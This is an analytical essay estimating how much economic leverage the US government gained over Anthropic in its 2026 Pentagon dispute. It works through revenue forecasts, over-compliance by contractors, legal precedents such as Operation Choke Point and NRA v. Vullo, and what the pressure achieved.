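In 2026 the government probably gained little leverage from firms it did not regulate. Anthropic forecast losses of at least roughly 13 times its Pentagon revenue, but it assumed that contractors would obey an order that no statute supported. Firms outside the ban mostly kept buying from Anthropic, and no public evidence shows that the company gave up either of its two limits.

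Leverage is the loss a government can credibly threaten, set against what carrying out the threat would cost the government itself. For a restricted vendor, the threatened loss has three parts:

threatened loss = direct + contractual + voluntary

- Direct losses are the government's own contracts with the vendor.
- Contractual losses are purchases that contractors must give up because the restriction binds them.
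- Voluntary losses are purchases by firms that are under no duty to leave.

Only the voluntary part comes from over-compliance. A purchase can move from one part to another when the law changes. Suppose a shipbuilder spends $1 million a year on Claude for Navy work and $2 million in its commercial business. While Hegseth's post was in force, all $3 million was a contractual loss. Now that a court has struck down the post, only the $1 million for Navy work is a contractual loss, and the shipbuilder would be over-complying if it also stopped using Claude in its commercial business.

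### Thirteen times the Pentagon revenue

The estimate of this leverage starts with sworn forecasts by two Anthropic executives, which The Standard printed in March. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector, expected to lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. He expected annual revenue of more than $500 million from the whole public sector in 2026, and warned that most or all of it could disappear if defense contractors cut ties. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, thought the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

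If "multiple billions" means $2 billion, then

$2 billion / $150 million ≈ 13

By this measure, the Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with losses 13 times as large as those from losing the Pentagon's own contracts. The ratio is rough because it compares ten months of lost revenue with a yearly figure.

| Part of a $2 billion loss | Amount | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts | $150 million | Direct |
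| Other public-sector sales | About $350 million | Mostly direct, though some may go through contractors |
| Everything else | About $1.5 billion | Contractual or voluntary, in unknown proportions |

The second row assumes that the $500 million includes the Pentagon's $150 million. The third row matters most for over-compliance, but Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of it. If a tenth of that amount were voluntary, over-compliance would add $150 million to the threat, as much as the Pentagon contracts. If half were voluntary, over-compliance would add $750 million, five times as much.

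The voluntary share was probably well below half when Rao made his forecast. He expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depended on the Pentagon, and Hegseth had ordered contractors to leave. Much of the leverage therefore came from the government claiming a power it later conceded it did not have.

These figures are all a plaintiff's forecasts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence of future losses "unrebutted", which means only that the government offered nothing against it.

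### Recalculating with the growth in customers

The share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose quickly in March, when the orders were at their broadest. If firms outside the ban ignored the orders, the government gained almost no leverage from voluntary compliance. In court, Anthropic described possible commercial losses of about $200 million. Even if over-compliance caused all of them, they would be only 1.3 times the value of the Pentagon contracts. The one completed cut was $5 million, about 3 percent of that value.

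Anthropic has also grown so much that the original $2 billion now looks small. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Its annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

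| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| $2 billion forecast loss against Pentagon contracts | 13 times |
| $2 billion against expected public-sector revenue | 4 times |
| $200 million of possible commercial losses against Pentagon contracts | 1.3 times |
| $2 billion against annualized revenue at the end of 2025 (about $9 billion) | 22 percent |
| $2 billion against annualized revenue in October 2026 | 2.5 percent |
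| $2 billion against third-quarter sales | 11 days' revenue |

The ratio of 13 measures how far the threat extended beyond the Pentagon's own spending, not how badly the loss would have hurt Anthropic. That harm depends on the company's overall size and finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, enough to cover a $2 billion loss many times over.

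The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the designation did not stigmatize the company. Lin reasonably found that these figures had little value as evidence because her injunction was already protecting Anthropic by then. Rao was forecasting what would happen if the orders stayed in force, and they lasted in full for only 27 days.

It is also unclear whether the possible loss has grown with the company. If it stayed at $2 billion, the threat became much weaker as the company grew. But if a lasting ban on contractors would still remove 22 percent of revenue, the loss at October's revenue would be about $18 billion a year, or 120 times the Pentagon contracts. The share at risk has probably fallen, because many of Anthropic's new customers probably have no military work, but no published figures show how much of its revenue comes from customers that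 do.

The forecast is therefore more useful for judging what Anthropic might have feared in February. The later growth is a better guide to what a vendor should fear next time. On February 24, Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon would stop Anthropic from working with the department, "anyone affiliated" with it, or any other agency. When Amodei refused two days later, he knew that the threat included Anthropic's business with other companies.

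### What makes the threat believable

A threat gives the government leverage only if the vendor believes that the government will carry it out and that customers will react. The government carried out its threat against Anthropic within about an hour of the deadline, so other vendors have reason to take the next ultimatum seriously. But most commercial customers "shrugged it off", as Ramp's economist put it, which made the threat less believable for any vendor that sells mainly to firms without military work.

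The government also kept seeking Anthropic's help. According to Lin's judgment, senior White House officials had "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about Mythos on April 17. Around the same time, according to news reports she cited, the White House budget office was setting up rules to let agencies use the model. A bank's lawyer who reads that federal agencies want Anthropic's newest model has less reason to think that buying Claude will anger the government.

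Hegseth weakened his threat to exclude Anthropic by raising the Defense Production Act as an alternative. A buyer that talks of compelling a sale reveals that it badly wants the product. Trump did the same when he posted a threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out.

The court rulings strengthened the Pentagon's threat to end a vendor's direct sales and its use in contractors' Pentagon work, but for now they prevent the Pentagon from threatening contractors' other dealings with the vendor. The Pentagon could still quietly favor contractors that avoid Anthropic, but a threat it doesn't state clearly is less useful for extracting a concession.

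The government also loses some of its leverage once it imposes a penalty. Before February 27, Anthropic could have avoided the designation by giving in, or at least may have thought it could. Afterward, it had lost the Pentagon's business, and the government could only offer to restore it. That offer is worth less to Anthropic as its other revenue grows.

### What the government pays

Carrying out the threat meant removing a tool that the military was using. The news site Semafor reported in March that the military had recently used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, and quoted an analyst who expected its removal to be "painful". By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune. On September 11, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the classified work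 was about to follow. The Pentagon was therefore still using Claude for some classified work after the September 1 deadline in its removal memorandum.

The Pentagon's first threat was harder to believe because switching vendors would hurt the Pentagon itself. But once it has tested replacements, it can drop the next vendor more easily. Spreading its work over several vendors gives it leverage over each of them, even if no one else over-complies.

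The government may also deter companies it wants as suppliers. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say*, supply chain management professor Nada Sanders thought contract terms could become less negotiable and companies might hesitate to build ethical safeguards that could exclude them from government work. Contracting specialists made a similar point about innovative firms in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

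The largest AI companies so far show little sign of avoiding military work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military records that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They show close relationships with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. But contracts can't show which small companies decided not to bid.

In the first days of the dispute, Usama Fayyad, another expert in the Northeastern University article, warned of "a huge cratering" of Anthropic's business with other companies because they would hesitate to deal with it. That did not happen, although Lin's injunction removed the broadest orders before anyone could see their full effect.

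### Operation Choke Point and the fair banking order

American officials have pressured businesses through other companies before. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that handled money for merchants suspected of fraud. A fraudulent online lender cannot collect money if no bank will process its payments, so prosecutors could stop many lenders by investigating a few banks.

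Lawful businesses complained that banks were dropping them too. Many were payday lenders, which make small, short-term, high-interest loans and operate legally in many states. Banks also had a list of "high-risk" merchants that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published in 2011. The list put sellers of ammunition and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes.

The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014. Its inspector general reported in 2015 that the list had made it seem that the agency discouraged banks from serving those merchants, but found no evidence that the agency had used it to target banks. The Justice Department's internal review cleared its lawyers of improperly targeting lawful lenders. If those findings are right, lawful businesses may have lost accounts without officials intending it. The department declared the operation over in 2017.

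Choke Point resembles the voluntary part of the threat against Anthropic more closely than Hegseth's post does, because no official ordered banks to drop ammunition dealers. But most companies that buy Claude have no examiner, and they would lose more by leaving than a bank loses by closing a small dealer's account. The same kind of official disapproval should therefore lead fewer of them to leave.

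In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which criticized Choke Point. It told bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalize those banks where appropriate. The order thus pressures banks to keep customers, the opposite of Choke Point's pressure to drop some.

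Less than seven months later, Trump and Hegseth issued their orders against Anthropic. The banking order did not restrict those orders, because it applies to financial services. It might protect Anthropic if a bank closed the company's account over its politics, but not if the bank cancelled its own Claude subscription. The principle behind the banking order is still hard to reconcile with Hegseth's post, in which he told private companies to stop lawful dealings with a business that the administration had attacked as "radical left".

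A similar rule for AI would be difficult to write. A bank account is a fairly standard service, and a refusal is easy to identify. But a company chooses software for many reasons, so it could nearly always cite price or accuracy to explain rejecting a vendor.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

The main Supreme Court precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, the head of New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

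The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not threaten those companies with government action to punish or suppress the group's speech. The Court considered four factors, none of which decides a case alone. Lin did not apply them to Hegseth's post, but doing so is straightforward.

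| Factor | Vullo, as the NRA alleged | Hegseth's post |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A private offer of leniency | A public order, "effective immediately" |
| Power over the listener | She regulated the insurers | He could deny contractors future work |
| How listeners understood it | Lloyd's agreed to cut back its business with gun groups | Contractors began reassessing their use of Claude |
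| Mention of consequences | Leniency if Lloyd's cooperated | None stated, though Lin found an implicit threat |

The post looks more like coercion than persuasion on each factor, although its author named no penalty. Lin used *Vullo* more narrowly, to answer the government's argument that its dispute with Anthropic was about a contract and involved no speech. She wrote that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument when New York attacked the NRA through its business relationships.

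She also distinguished the government's powers as a buyer from its power to govern. Courts give officials more freedom in managing government contracts, even if a contractor's speech is involved. The government's lawyer conceded that this more lenient test covers only decisions to keep or end contracts. The Pentagon may therefore set terms for the software in its radar, but it has to meet the stricter test when it tells the radar maker what to buy for the company's marketing department.

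*Vullo* protects only speech, so a vendor that loses business for another reason cannot rely on it. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. On that view, the surviving designation did not punish speech. Hegseth's ban would still have been unlawful, because no statute authorized it.

A company can also win the legal argument and recover no damages from the official. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The Supreme Court's ruling would make that defense harder to use for an official who pressures a vendor's customers today, but the vendor may still lose customers while it waits for a judgment.

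The line between lawful persuasion and threats leaves officials considerable room. When Michael posted in September that Anthropic was still a designated risk, he was describing the law and threatened nobody, but a nervous supplier might have dropped Claude anyway. When firms over-comply in this way, an official can get through persuasion part of what the courts would not let him get through a threat.

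### Is an AI vendor a chokepoint?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use international networks to coerce others. Some networks have a few hubs that almost everyone has to use. A government with legal authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect"), if it has domestic laws and agencies that allow it to use the hub this way.

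Their main financial example is the SWIFT messaging network. American officials obtained data from it to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, the European Union made SWIFT cut off many Iranian banks, which had no good substitute for the network.

The March designation reverses this pattern. If Anthropic is the hub and its customers are the outer points, the government tried to use the customers against the hub. But Claude's customers can often switch, since many already pay a second vendor, so the theory fits better if the Pentagon is the hub. A shipbuilder has no substitute for the US Navy as a customer, so it will give up a useful AI model to keep the Navy's business. That also explains why the pressure had so little effect on retailers, which do not depend on Pentagon business.

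The June export order fits the theory much better, because the government used its authority over an American company to cut off foreign users directly. The chokepoint was still incomplete, since those users could turn to Anthropic's older models, OpenAI or Google. But OpenAI and Google are also American, so restricting all the leading American vendors would create a stronger chokepoint than restricting any one of them, if the government has the legal authority to do so.

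There may be a small panopticon effect as well. After June, Anthropic promised to report malicious activity, so the government may learn about some users through the company. Such reporting is far narrower than access to a whole network's records, and it has an obvious security purpose.

Anthropic's suppliers are a more serious vulnerability than its customers. It had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic and also work for the Pentagon. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have forced them to choose between the two. If both had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could have been left unable to serve any of its customers, including those that had ignored the orders. A calculation of lost sales leaves out this risk.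 There is no sign that either company stopped supplying Anthropic, and Lin's ruling removed the order that might have required them to stop.

### What the pressure obtained

A threat that costs a vendor billions but changes nothing has failed as a bargaining tool, so results are a better test of leverage than forecasts.

| Episode | Pressure from the government | What the company accepted |
|---|---|---|
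| Anthropic, talks from fall 2025 | A demand to drop all limits, with no known threat of designation | An end to most of its limits |
| Anthropic, February and March 2026 | Designation, and a ban on contractors' dealings | No known change to its last two limits |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A direct order cutting off foreign users | New commitments on security and reporting |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | No known threat | A contract for all lawful uses |

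Anthropic gave up more in ordinary negotiations than it did under the threat. The comparison favors negotiation, since a company naturally gives up the limits it values least and fights for the rest. Still, the threat failed on the point Hegseth cared about. On February 27, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

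Anthropic kept negotiating briefly after the designation. The pressure may have sped up the talks or changed the wording on offer, but the talks ended without a deal. Anthropic later spent "substantial resources" on securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. That could be a gesture to the government, though it also helps Anthropic sell a model that finds security flaws.

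In June the government got clear results within 18 days. The concessions were closer to what the company already wanted to do, so they were easier to make. The pressure also came from a direct order, not from over-compliant customers.

Those concessions satisfied Commerce Secretary Lutnick but did not end the dispute with the Pentagon. A vendor has less reason to make concessions to one department if another will keep punishing it.

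The threat may have worked best on rival firms, but this is hard to establish. OpenAI signed a deal within hours of Hegseth's post. According to Northeastern University, its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "sloppy" and was working to revise it. The company must have begun talks before the designation and was already open to military work, so it had commercial reasons to accept the Pentagon's terms, although it also knew about Hegseth's ultimatum.

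A researcher would need the drafts that OpenAI and other vendors exchanged with the Pentagon before and after February 24 to separate the two motives. If a vendor asked for strict limits in January and dropped them in the last days of February, Anthropic's example probably influenced it. If its January draft already allowed all lawful uses, the Pentagon could have gained as much by offering a contract without the threat.
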